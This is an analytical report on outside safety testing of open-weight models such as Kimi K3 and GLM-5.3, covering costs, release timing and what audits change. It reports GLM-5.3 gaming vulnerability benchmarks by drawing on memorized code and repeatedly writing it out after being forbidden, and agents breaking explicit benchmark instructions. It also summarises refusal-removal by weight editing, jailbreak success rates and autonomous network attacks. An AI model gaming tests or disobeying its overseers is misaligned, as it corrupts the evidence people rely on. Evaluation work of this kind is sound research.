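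The cost of a hosted test depends on what the developer charges and how much the model writes, so a model's size is a poor guide to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-5.2, yet Artificial Analysis put its cost per task at $0.04, against $0.32 for GLM-5.2. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 and charges $15 for K3, which has nearly three times as many parameters but used 21% fewer output tokens on the Artificial Analysis index.

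### What a hosting company's service gives up

Most outsiders will find a hosting company cheaper than a server, and some hosts charge less if customers can wait for replies. Doubleword charges Moonshot's list price for immediate replies from K3 and half that for overnight replies. The overnight rate suits a set of separate questions but hardly an agent, which needs each reply before it can take the next step. If every reply took a full day, an 83-turn task would take almost three months.

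A tester who runs a model through a hosting service also loses control over how it runs. CAISI avoided Z.ai, DeepSeek and other hosts when it assessed GLM-5.2, and warns that tests through them may give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Moonshot AI says that reasoning is always on in K3 and that users can adjust only the level of effort. When Agarwal tested K3 through Together, reasoning was off. Those results may therefore come from a configuration that Moonshot did not intend, and they do not show how K3 behaves when run as Moonshot recommends.

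A host also sees every question. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, calls one of its task sets "semi-private". CAISI explains that this is because a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks. Leaked questions can end up in training data, and leaked biology questions may be dangerous in themselves. A contract can forbid the host to keep the questions, but the tester can't easily check whether the host complies.

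Hosts may depend on the developer too. According to the news site TechInformed, K3's licence requires qualifying hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. A host that wants to keep its agreement has a reason to avoid annoying Moonshot, which could make it a less reliable partner for a critical audit. The licence exempts internal use, so an evaluator with its own servers can run private tests without such an agreement.

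### Why volunteers struggle

A group of volunteers has no budget for these costs, and nobody in it has a duty to start work when a model comes out. Princeton University's HAL already had software that a new group would lack, which runs many agent benchmarks in the same way and records the tokens used. Even so, Hugging Face reports that HAL had stopped evaluating new models by April 2026 to work on the reliability of its results.

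The HAL team had good scientific reasons for the pause. On two of its benchmarks, faults in the test environment occurred in about 40% of runs. In more than 60% of failed tasks, agents broke the benchmark's explicit instructions in their final answer. The pause also fits academic incentives, because a better method usually earns more credit than another run of an old test. We can't tell from one case which reason mattered more. HAL did not cover the models that came out during the pause.

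Funding also tends to arrive late. Hugging Face argues that universities do not currently set aside research computing for repeated evaluations, and notes that one run of a popular agent benchmark can cost up to $2,829, which can be more than a doctoral student's travel budget for a year. Researchers who apply for a grant after a release have to wait for the decision while people download the model, but if they apply earlier, they cannot name the model they will test. Reuel and colleagues recommend sustained funding for third-party evaluators, which would not be tied to a particular release.

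In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues held ten interviews with people from organisations that develop models. The interviews are therefore only indirect evidence about volunteers, but they help to explain why so much work falls to outsiders. Interviewees cited the low commercial priority of such evaluations as well as practical obstacles. Someone at a non-profit developer blamed a lack of research staff, and another interviewee called designing new evaluation frameworks "incredibly time consuming".

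Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how detailed their reporting on social effects was. Part of that difference must come from how the team collected its sources, because it included developers' release reports even if they said nothing about a subject, but found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of that subject. The comparison shows that outsiders who do this work report it in detail, but it cannot show that there are enough of them.

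### Paying for the same test several times

Groups that don't coordinate often pay for the same results. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to run overlapping models on overlapping benchmarks. In one real case, an independent researcher spent $46,000 to reproduce results that HAL had already paid for.

Some duplicate testing is worth paying for, as testers' agreement on GLM-5.2's cyber skills showed. But repeating a test is most useful when researchers can compare results task by task, and evaluators often publish only a single score, without the prompts or agent software they used.

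EvalEval, a research coalition that Hugging Face hosts with the University of Edinburgh and the non-profit EleutherAI, has designed Every Eval Ever, a common format for test results. It comes with programs that convert records from Inspect and other test frameworks. EvalEval's *Introducing Evaluation Cards* adds a way to read and interpret the collected reports. A new group could look up existing results for a baseline model and spend its own money on tests that nobody has run.

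Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result just twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. This seems overstated for agent benchmarks, because using a result twice halves the cost per use, and the methods for shrinking these benchmarks save at least as much. The claim is more plausible for tests in which the agent has to train a model, because there is no general method for shrinking those. Hugging Face also has an interest in the project's success.

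Some test material is hazardous to share, even in a common format. Detailed results from a biology test may reveal questions that the evaluator meant to keep private, and a public archive would then spread them. Groups could publish a code number and score for each question and share the text only under an agreement. Someone has to sign that agreement and keep the questions secure for years, which is hard for a collaboration that breaks up after one paper.

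### Safe harbours and flaw reporting

Some testers also risk legal trouble or the loss of an account. A safe harbour is a promise, by a company or in law, not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours only for auditors who follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody would be responsible for harm caused by a careless test.

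Open weights remove part of this problem, because Moonshot cannot close the account of someone who runs K3 on private servers. But most evaluations also use closed models as baselines or graders, and a tester can lose access to those, as happened when OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access over biology questions. A safe harbour that covered only the model under test would not have helped. The government institutes solve the problem with individual agreements, which a volunteer is unlikely to get.

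Reuel and colleagues also want safe harbours, but for developers who report in good faith, because the fear of lawsuits and bad publicity discourages disclosure. Protecting developers would give auditors more information, but it would not restore an auditor's access to a closed model.

Reuel and colleagues also mention coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security in which someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, then publishes after an agreed time. For a hosted model, that usually means telling one company. The developer of an open-weight model can repair only its own service and future versions, so hosts and the makers of modified copies need the warning too. By the time a volunteer has told all of them, the flaw is hardly secret. There is also no standard waiting period, and Agarwal's four days were short for a company that has to reproduce the results before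 replying.

### Is an audit a public good?

Economics offers a general explanation for the shortage of audits. A public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others, and from which it is hard to exclude those who haven't paid. A published audit fits this definition. If n organisations use a model, each gains b from the audit, and the audit costs C, then

the audit is worth doing if n × b > C
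but a single organisation will pay for it alone only if b > C

Suppose 1,000 companies use K3 and each would gain $1,000 from knowing its weaknesses. Together they would gain $1 million from the audit, almost four times the cost of the large evaluation, but no company would spend $270,000 to gain $1,000. Each does better by waiting for someone else to pay, which would explain why taxpayers and donors fund so much of the work.

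It does not explain why Cisco, Ubicloud and Anthropic have tested open-weight models at their own expense and published the results. They sell competing or related products, so the results can bring them business. Their own benefit, b, can therefore exceed the cost, C, even if they ignore everyone else's gain.

A large company that plans to build K3 into its products may also have enough at stake to pay for a test, but it has little reason to publish results that would help its competitors. The theory therefore predicts a shortage of published audits more clearly than a shortage of testing, and nobody can count the tests that companies keep private.

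The theory also doesn't explain delays after someone has paid. According to a Just Security article by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the US State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. If this account is right, a larger budget would have done little to get the first results published sooner. The account comes from one person, who was arguing for faster testing of Chinese models. The report that CAISI published in September 2025 also covered two later DeepSeek models, so some of its work must have come after that first week.

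## Can the testing be done before the weights are out?

Outsiders can start testing a model before its weights are released if the developer either gives chosen testers private access under a contract or stages the release, with a hosted service first and the weights later. Private access can allow deeper testing, because the developer may share unfinished results, training data and versions without safeguards, but the developer sets the terms. During a staged release, anyone with an account can test the hosted model and publish the results without the developer's permission, but they can see only what the service allows.

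### METR's review of gpt-oss

METR was one of the outsiders who checked OpenAI's method for retraining gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI gave METR the early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. The draft's preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model retrained in the same way, so METR began its review without any results from gpt-oss itself.

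Starting this early meant that METR could still influence the experiments. Its main concern was ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests but not on this one. A model that beat the experts here too might reach "High", the level at which OpenAI's rules treat a capability as dangerous. METR asked OpenAI to check the test more thoroughly and to train the model on material closer to it. An earlier version of ProtocolQA turned out to overestimate performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. It also added training examples made by having o3 insert errors into biology protocols.

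METR also asked OpenAI to distinguish refusals from lack of ability. OpenAI responded with results for a version of gpt-oss trained only to stop refusing, which readers can compare with those for the fully retrained version.

METR marked six of its 17 recommendations as urgent. Its own count of what OpenAI adopted looks like this:

| Type of recommendation | Adopted, out of all | Adopted, out of those marked urgent |
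|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| More tests | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 0 of 1 | none made |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI says it adopted nine recommendations. METR classes its sixth urgent recommendation as partly addressed, and counting that one would raise the total from eight to nine, which may explain the difference. On either count, OpenAI did much more to strengthen the tests it had already planned than to add new ones.

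METR's sixth recommendation, that OpenAI state clearly what would make a model "High", matters most to whether early testing can stop a release. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When asked again, it said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore check how OpenAI measured the danger, but not what result would have led it to withhold the weights. Wallace and colleagues report that the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI rates below "High", and that it might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models. They write that these results "contributed to" the decision to release.

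METR's review also did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and it took OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker's resources as given. The threat OpenAI tested for would not include a biology start-up that retrained gpt-oss at great expense and published the result for others to build on.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve its account before publication. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but it disclosed that it had made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It deleted a comparison of the published paper with the earlier draft, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. The comparison was about how OpenAI had responded on its thresholds, the point on which METR remained dissatisfied.

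### Apertus and its intermediate versions

A developer can also make early testing easier by keeping the right files. Apertus 1.5 is a family of open models led by three Swiss institutions: the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Its technical report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), includes an appendix on manual tests before the release, which covered weapons of mass destruction, offensive cybersecurity, sexual abuse, disinformation and harmful health advice, among other subjects. The report also has a section on external evaluation.

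The Apertus project publishes the version of the model from after each main stage of training, including the base version from before it learned to follow instructions. A tester can compare these versions to see what each stage changed, instead of trying to undo the safety training. The public got the files only at release, but they exist earlier, and any developer that trains in stages could give them to outside testers under a contract before release. Testing a base model is still a poor substitute for training the model for a harmful purpose as an attacker would, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The two Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, are also far smaller than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, so delaying their release to test them more thoroughly would probably prevent less harm.

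### Kimi K3, tested between service and weights

Kimi K3's staged release gave UK AISI and CAISI at most 11 days for testing between the day the service opened, 16 July 2026, and the planned release of the weights. They published their joint assessment after seven days.

One of their two tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser-attack tasks in which a model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. All of K3's credit came from earlier stages. It did not reach the last stage on any task, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

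The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had also used for GLM-5.2. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. They also listed how their network differs from a real one: nobody defends it, setting off alarms has no consequences for the attacker, and the designers included a route that works.

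One success in ten is enough to show that K3 can complete the attack, but it says little about how often. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If K3 finishes the attack in 10% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail 35% of the time, so the institutes could easily have reported that K3 never finished it. If the true rate were 5%, all ten would fail 60% of the time. This is a serious weakness in a test that must finish within days, because an attacker can keep trying for months.

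Moonshot's service limited which tests the institutes could run, but K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, so refusals did not lower its scores.

Nothing public suggests that the findings changed the release. The assessment makes no recommendation about the release, and Moonshot kept to its planned date of 27 July. The results may have given Moonshot no strong reason to wait. K3 was well behind the best closed models, although ahead of every earlier open-weight model. A developer that wanted to fix the missing safeguards would have had four days to retrain the model and test it again.

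### GLM-5.3 and a delay for safety

Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks. It publicly gave safety as the reason, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios reports that until the release, only selected security partners would get access, in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes a looser arrangement, in which the limits applied to the most sensitive cybersecurity functions, and verified users could also apply to use those functions.

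A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. The researcher, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), took it as a sign that Chinese developers were managing these risks better. Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral observer.

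On its Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3, Z.ai calls the model's dangerous skill "emergent" and says that it "developed faster than we expected". But according to Axios, Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. Both can be true if the model learned more from the practice than Z.ai intended. Still, a developer that trains a model to find security flaws can expect that it will need to test the result, and can book testers before training ends.

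Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training would carry over to downloaded copies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register for their models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

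The delay lasted only 11 days if noze has the right date for the weights. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a full two weeks, which would put the release of the weights on 28 August. CAISI had not published its assessment by either date. Hugging Face had counted 410,074 downloads of the main model by 6 September, 11 days before the assessment appeared.

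Z.ai's page gives scores on 16 benchmarks, three of them for cyber skills, and explains how to run the model. It includes no findings from the security partners and no figures for refusals. The partners may have found and fixed serious problems, but people who download the model cannot learn about them from this page. For outsiders, a period of restricted access with no published results is closer to private access than to the open testing K3 received.

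### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

Public results from outside came only after the weights, over about six weeks. The table sets them beside Z.ai's own scores.

| Tester | Published | Main cyber results |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (developer) | 14 August | 84.5% on CyberGym, 54.4% on ExploitBench |
| CAISI | 17 September | Most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, about four months behind leading US models |
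| Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic | 29 September | Complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench |
| Irregular | Late October | Completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | More than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at writing attack code |

Testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance on earlier open-weight models. Z.ai's claim that it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests fits the Japanese finding. Z.ai's 54.4% and Anthropic's 12% (50 of 410) come from the same benchmark but measure different things. Z.ai gave credit for intermediate stages and combined several results for each task, while Anthropic counted only attempts that ended in a complete attack.

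Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, completed 56 of the 410 attempts. The gap between 50 and 56 is too small to show which model is better. On a harder internal benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, Mythos Preview on 6% and Kimi K3 on none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Even the difference between four successes and none would arise by chance about one time in eight if the models were equally good. The comparison with Mythos Preview is easier to believe because it fits CAISI's estimate. Fasano and colleagues say Mythos Preview was announced five months before their report, or roughly four months before GLM-5.3.

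Anthropic also had human researchers work with the model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in one session GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser component and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two known flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Such sessions show what a skilled person can do with the model, which a benchmark score doesn't, but they cannot establish a success rate.

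Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and is considering a stock market listing, according to Tom's Hardware, so a report that a free rival is dangerous may help its business. This conflict of interest matters less for the capability findings, because CAISI and Irregular also found GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model they had tested. The safeguard findings depend more on trusting Anthropic. In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Others can repeat the GLM-5.3 tests on the published weights, but the hosted Claude models may have changed since Anthropic tested them.

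Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks in Irregular's 13 scenarios. After an initial break-in, the model used its access to reach internal services. It also coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, although The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical.

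Irregular also found a problem that affects every result based on public code. It hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized in training, so it could partly compare the altered program with the original. In later tests, Irregular forbade the model to write out memorized code, but the model repeatedly did so. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code is already in the model.

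This casts some doubt on Z.ai's 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Z.ai removed the programs' version histories and restricted the model's internet access to prevent cheating, but neither measure addresses what the model may have memorized in training. The score might still be accurate, since Irregular tested different tasks, and closed models have memorized public code too. Baptista and Chen noted at the launch that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results. To check for memorization before a release, a tester needs private code that the model has never seen, which takes time to write but can be prepared in advance.

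### What early testing misses

The GLM-5.3 results show how much a test of the hosted model can miss. Tom's Hardware reports that the released version refused plainly worded harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. After Anthropic edited the weights to remove the refusals, the refusal rate fell to 6%, and to 14% for Flash. Kumari reports that the edited model could still do most of its normal tasks. Someone who tested the model only through Z.ai's service could have measured the original refusal rate, and perhaps found some ways around the refusals, but could not have measured the rate after the edit.

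Tom's Hardware considers this finding less surprising than Anthropic makes it sound, because edited models of this kind are already common. It also says that running one takes enormous computing power, but that is not a great obstacle for a well-funded attacker. GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.2, so it fits on a single large server, and Flash needs less hardware.

Hosted access is more useful for measuring skill. K3 attempted everything the institutes asked of it, so removing its refusals would probably have changed those results little, though retraining it for attacks might have changed them a lot. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvements come from later training. If that is right, the later training alone more than doubled the ExploitBench score. Few attackers have Z.ai's training data or computing power, but the example shows that testing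 the published weights cannot set an upper limit on how capable others could make the model.

Testing retrained versions before release therefore requires the developer's help. The developer can give outsiders the weights early, offer them retraining as a service, or do the retraining itself and let them inspect the method, as OpenAI did. All three take time. OpenAI's limit of 14 business days for METR's extra suggestions is nearly three weeks, longer than the time between the launch of the service and the release of the weights for either K3 or GLM-5.3. A developer that wants outside tests of a retrained model would have to plan for a longer wait.

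A short window also favours automated tests, which is probably one reason K3's weights came out with government results on hacking but none on biology. Human testing can sometimes be quick, as Anthropic's 20 minutes of attention shows, but the right person has to be free that week. Z.ai also strengthened its safeguards during the delay, so the results of a refusal test run on the first day might not have applied to the weights it eventually published.

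Counting from 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, CAISI's assessment took 34 days, Anthropic's 46 and the Japanese institute's 77. If Z.ai had waited for all of them, the weights would have come out in November. The testing itself probably needed less time, because outsiders who were not among Z.ai's partners may have had to wait for the weights, and testers work faster when they have a deadline, as the seven days for K3 suggest. A fixed window of about a month might have been enough for CAISI.

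### Who would hold back the weights?

An early, accurate finding prevents harm only if someone can delay the release of the weights and chooses to. In all three cases, only the developer could do this. METR could recommend changes to OpenAI's tests but had no say in the release. UK AISI and CAISI could warn the public about K3 but could not make Moonshot wait. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 before any of the public outside assessments, because of what it already knew about the model, and decided by itself when to end the delay.

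A delay is also useful only if people use the time to reduce the risk. Z.ai could use its two weeks to improve refusals, which anyone with the weights can remove, and to let its partners look for flaws in their own software, which may have been more useful. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview without releasing it publicly, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But they had months with the model. AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If defenders have about four months between the release of a closed model and that of an open one that can match it, Z.ai's delay added roughly a tenth to that time.

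An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and companies' systems. This is a strong argument against trying to stop the spread permanently, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than a month after Moonshot published K3, and a longer delay by one company would not have bound the next. But it is a weaker argument against testing before release, because governments preparing for such models need to know what the models can do, preferably while there is still time to patch. The assessment of K3 gave them that information four days in advance.

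Developers could give early findings more influence by saying beforehand how they would act on them. METR would prefer that developers publish their risk thresholds and not revise them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests sharing updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. Reviewers could then see whether a result had crossed a threshold, and a developer that released the weights anyway would have to explain why. OpenAI says it has such thresholds for biology and chemistry, so it would only need to share them.

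## What can an audit still change after the download?

Most of the public evaluations of these models came out after the weights, and all of those face the objection that nobody can recall a published file. A determined attacker can download it on the first day, remove the refusals and run it where no company can watch. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards of an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". If so, an audit published two months later only records a risk that people already face. It could even add to the risk, because attackers could learn from it which model is good at hacking and which trick gets past its refusals.

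This is true of the file and of that attacker, but most people who hold a copy don't want to keep its faults, and things other than the model can change. A company would want to know if its email assistant obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages. Software makers can also fix the programs that a model is good at attacking, and those fixes work against every copy of the model.

### Users and hosting companies

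An organisation that has not yet chosen a model can use an audit to avoid a bad one. An organisation that already runs the audited model can add a filter, remove some of the model's tools or switch to another model. The audit is also in time for anyone who downloads the model afterwards, and most of the large models that Lambert and Brand followed got most of their early downloads after the first month.

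How useful an audit is to a buyer depends on the fault it finds. CAISI's results on hijacking, for instance, might lead a company to make its assistant ask a person before it sends money or files. The company gains little from knowing how well GLM-5.2 attacks browsers, because that skill mostly endangers other people. The fastest government results have been about cyberattacks, so they are among the least useful to buyers.

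Evaluation reports come out before anyone can react to them, so evidence that they influenced buyers has to come from the buyers themselves. Companies seldom have a reason to announce that they rejected a model, so such rejections could be common without any public record of them.

Hosting companies can screen requests, check who their customers are or stop offering a model. This affects many people, since few can afford the servers for the largest models, but it does not stop an attacker who can. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how their team at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. No provider, including Z.ai, blocked or refused any of this work. Some of the Firefox versions they attacked must have come out in October, after CAISI and Anthropic had published their findings about the model's hacking skills.

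The team had presented the task as a security exercise, but says its actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. Any restrictions the hosts had introduced by then were too weak to stop it. Stricter ones would also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face learned when closed models blocked its investigation of a break-in.

### What happened at Firefox

Mozilla publishes Firefox's code, so anyone can read a security fix before most users have it. An attacker can work out which flaw the fix repairs and use that flaw against people who still run the old version. The time between publishing a fix and getting it onto users' computers is called the patch gap.

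Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on those too.

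To break into the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 had to combine a flaw from the patch gap with a second one that nobody had published. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the second flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Epoch AI published its report two days later, 65 days after the release of the GLM-5.3 weights.

In this case, an evaluation of an open-weight model clearly led to a change. The report came too late to stop anyone from downloading GLM-5.3, but the private warning led to the browser flaw being repaired before the report was public. The repair protects updated browsers from that flaw no matter who runs the model or whether their copy still refuses harmful requests.

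Mozilla also announced a broader change on 29 October. It plans to publish fixes for different layers of defence at different times, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026). An attacker usually needs two flaws to take over Firefox: one to run code in the process that displays a page, and another to escape the sandbox, which limits that process's access to the computer. If the fixes are published separately, each would reveal only one part of the attack. Mozilla has not said when it will start doing this.

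There is only weak evidence that Epoch AI's test also led to this plan. Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* describes the plan and the test side by side without claiming that one caused the other. Closed models had already shown the same danger. Anthropic's *n days* reports that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox patches. GLM-5.3 probably played some part in the plan, because Mozilla says it has seen signs that the model can exploit fixes for flaws that stronger models found earlier.

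Mozilla had also begun to shorten the patch gap before GLM-5.3 existed. On 6 May, Meehan (2026) announced a move from roughly fortnightly to weekly scheduled updates in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*. A fix that just misses an update now waits up to 7 days for the next one instead of 14. An attacker who needs two days to build an attack still has up to five days to use it, and more if Mozilla needs longer for testing or users are slow to install the update.

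Defenders can prepare better if they hear about a capability early. The Firefox team has used leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI to look for flaws since February, and has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. But early warnings can be exaggerated. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, SecureWorld's *Alert* reported to security teams that the model had matched Mythos at finding bugs, based partly on Semgrep's tests. CAISI ranked it lower in a broader assessment a month later.

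### Does public criticism improve the next version?

The best-known evidence that audits change products comes from face analysis. In 2017, the Gender Shades study tested how well commercial services could tell men from women in photographs of members of parliament, chosen to balance gender and skin tone. Services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ all misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018.

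For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested new versions from the three companies in August 2018, along with the services of Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
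|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | — | 6.6% | — | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | — | 8.7% | — | 31.4 |

For darker-skinned women, error rates at the three named companies fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos still had gaps similar to those the named companies had in 2017. This suggests that naming the companies worked, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving from a worse starting point. The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random.

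The improvement may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which both had been publicly audited. Companies may fix what auditors measure and leave related faults alone. Companies' own figures also need checking. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, but it counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident. Outside researchers measured 16.97%.

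This result may not carry over to open-weight models, for two reasons. First, the face-analysis products were hosted services, so each company could give its customers the repaired version by replacing the old one on its servers. An open-weight developer can't make anyone switch to a better file, and people who benefit from the fault won't switch. Second, the repair made the face-analysis services more accurate overall, which customers wanted. Some customers will see stricter refusals as a defect, so an open-weight developer has less commercial reason to add them.

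CAISI's July report showed that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 accepted exploit-writing tasks. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 extra refusal training, but in October the model still accepted such tasks from both Irregular and Epoch AI. Z.ai may have left this behavior in place on purpose, since refusing these tasks would also hinder legitimate security work.

### Evidence for lawmakers

Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited the face-analysis audit in letters to three US federal agencies about police use of facial recognition. In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling the technology to police. These decisions followed large protests over racial equality, so the audit can be only part of the reason for them.

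Lawmakers can use evaluations of open-weight models to check predictions of harm. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, some commentators predicted a disaster if criminals got such a model. Tests of GLM-5.3 later showed that a model of roughly that level was free to download, so people could look for the predicted harm.

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, saw little effect about a month after the release. He wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked. "Black October" followed, a wave of disclosures of serious flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier view but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He also points out that an attack like the one on Firefox needs several more steps before it does harm,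 such as getting people to visit the page.

The wave of disclosures doesn't settle the matter, because defenders also use AI to find flaws and may be repairing more of them. But without the evaluations, nobody could say when a capability became freely available, and it would be harder to link any later harm to that capability.

Lawmakers also face evaluations that disagree. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US models in cyber skills, while Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind the best closed models. A government would therefore get quite different answers about how long it has to prepare after a closed model appears.

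### Can an audit beat the next version?

Developers replace their models quickly, so a slow audit may describe a version that is no longer the newest. The time left is

days before the successor = interval between versions − publication lag

The table applies this to an audit that takes 60 days, counting from the release of the weights.

| Version | Weights public | Successor's weights | Interval in days | Date of a 60-day audit | Days before the successor |
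|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2.5, by 22 February 2026 | up to 108 | 5 January 2026 | up to 48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.3, 25 August 2026 | 70 | 15 August 2026 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, due in early November 2026 | about 100 | 25 September 2026 | about 40 |

Kimi K2.5 was released by 22 February 2026 at the latest, because Lambert and Brand had 90 days of download figures for it by 23 May. Moonshot took 263 days to get from K2 Thinking to K3 and released at least K2.5 and K2.6 in between, so it averaged at most 88 days per version.

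A two-month audit would therefore usually come out before the successor's weights, though sometimes only shortly before. A two-month audit of GLM-5.2 would have come out one day after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, when many readers had already turned to the new model. AISI and CAISI published their results on GLM-5.2 in July, before that announcement. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its results 38 days after the GLM-5.3 weights came out. CAISI's public report on DeepSeek R1 came even later, after DeepSeek had released both R1-0528 and V3.1.

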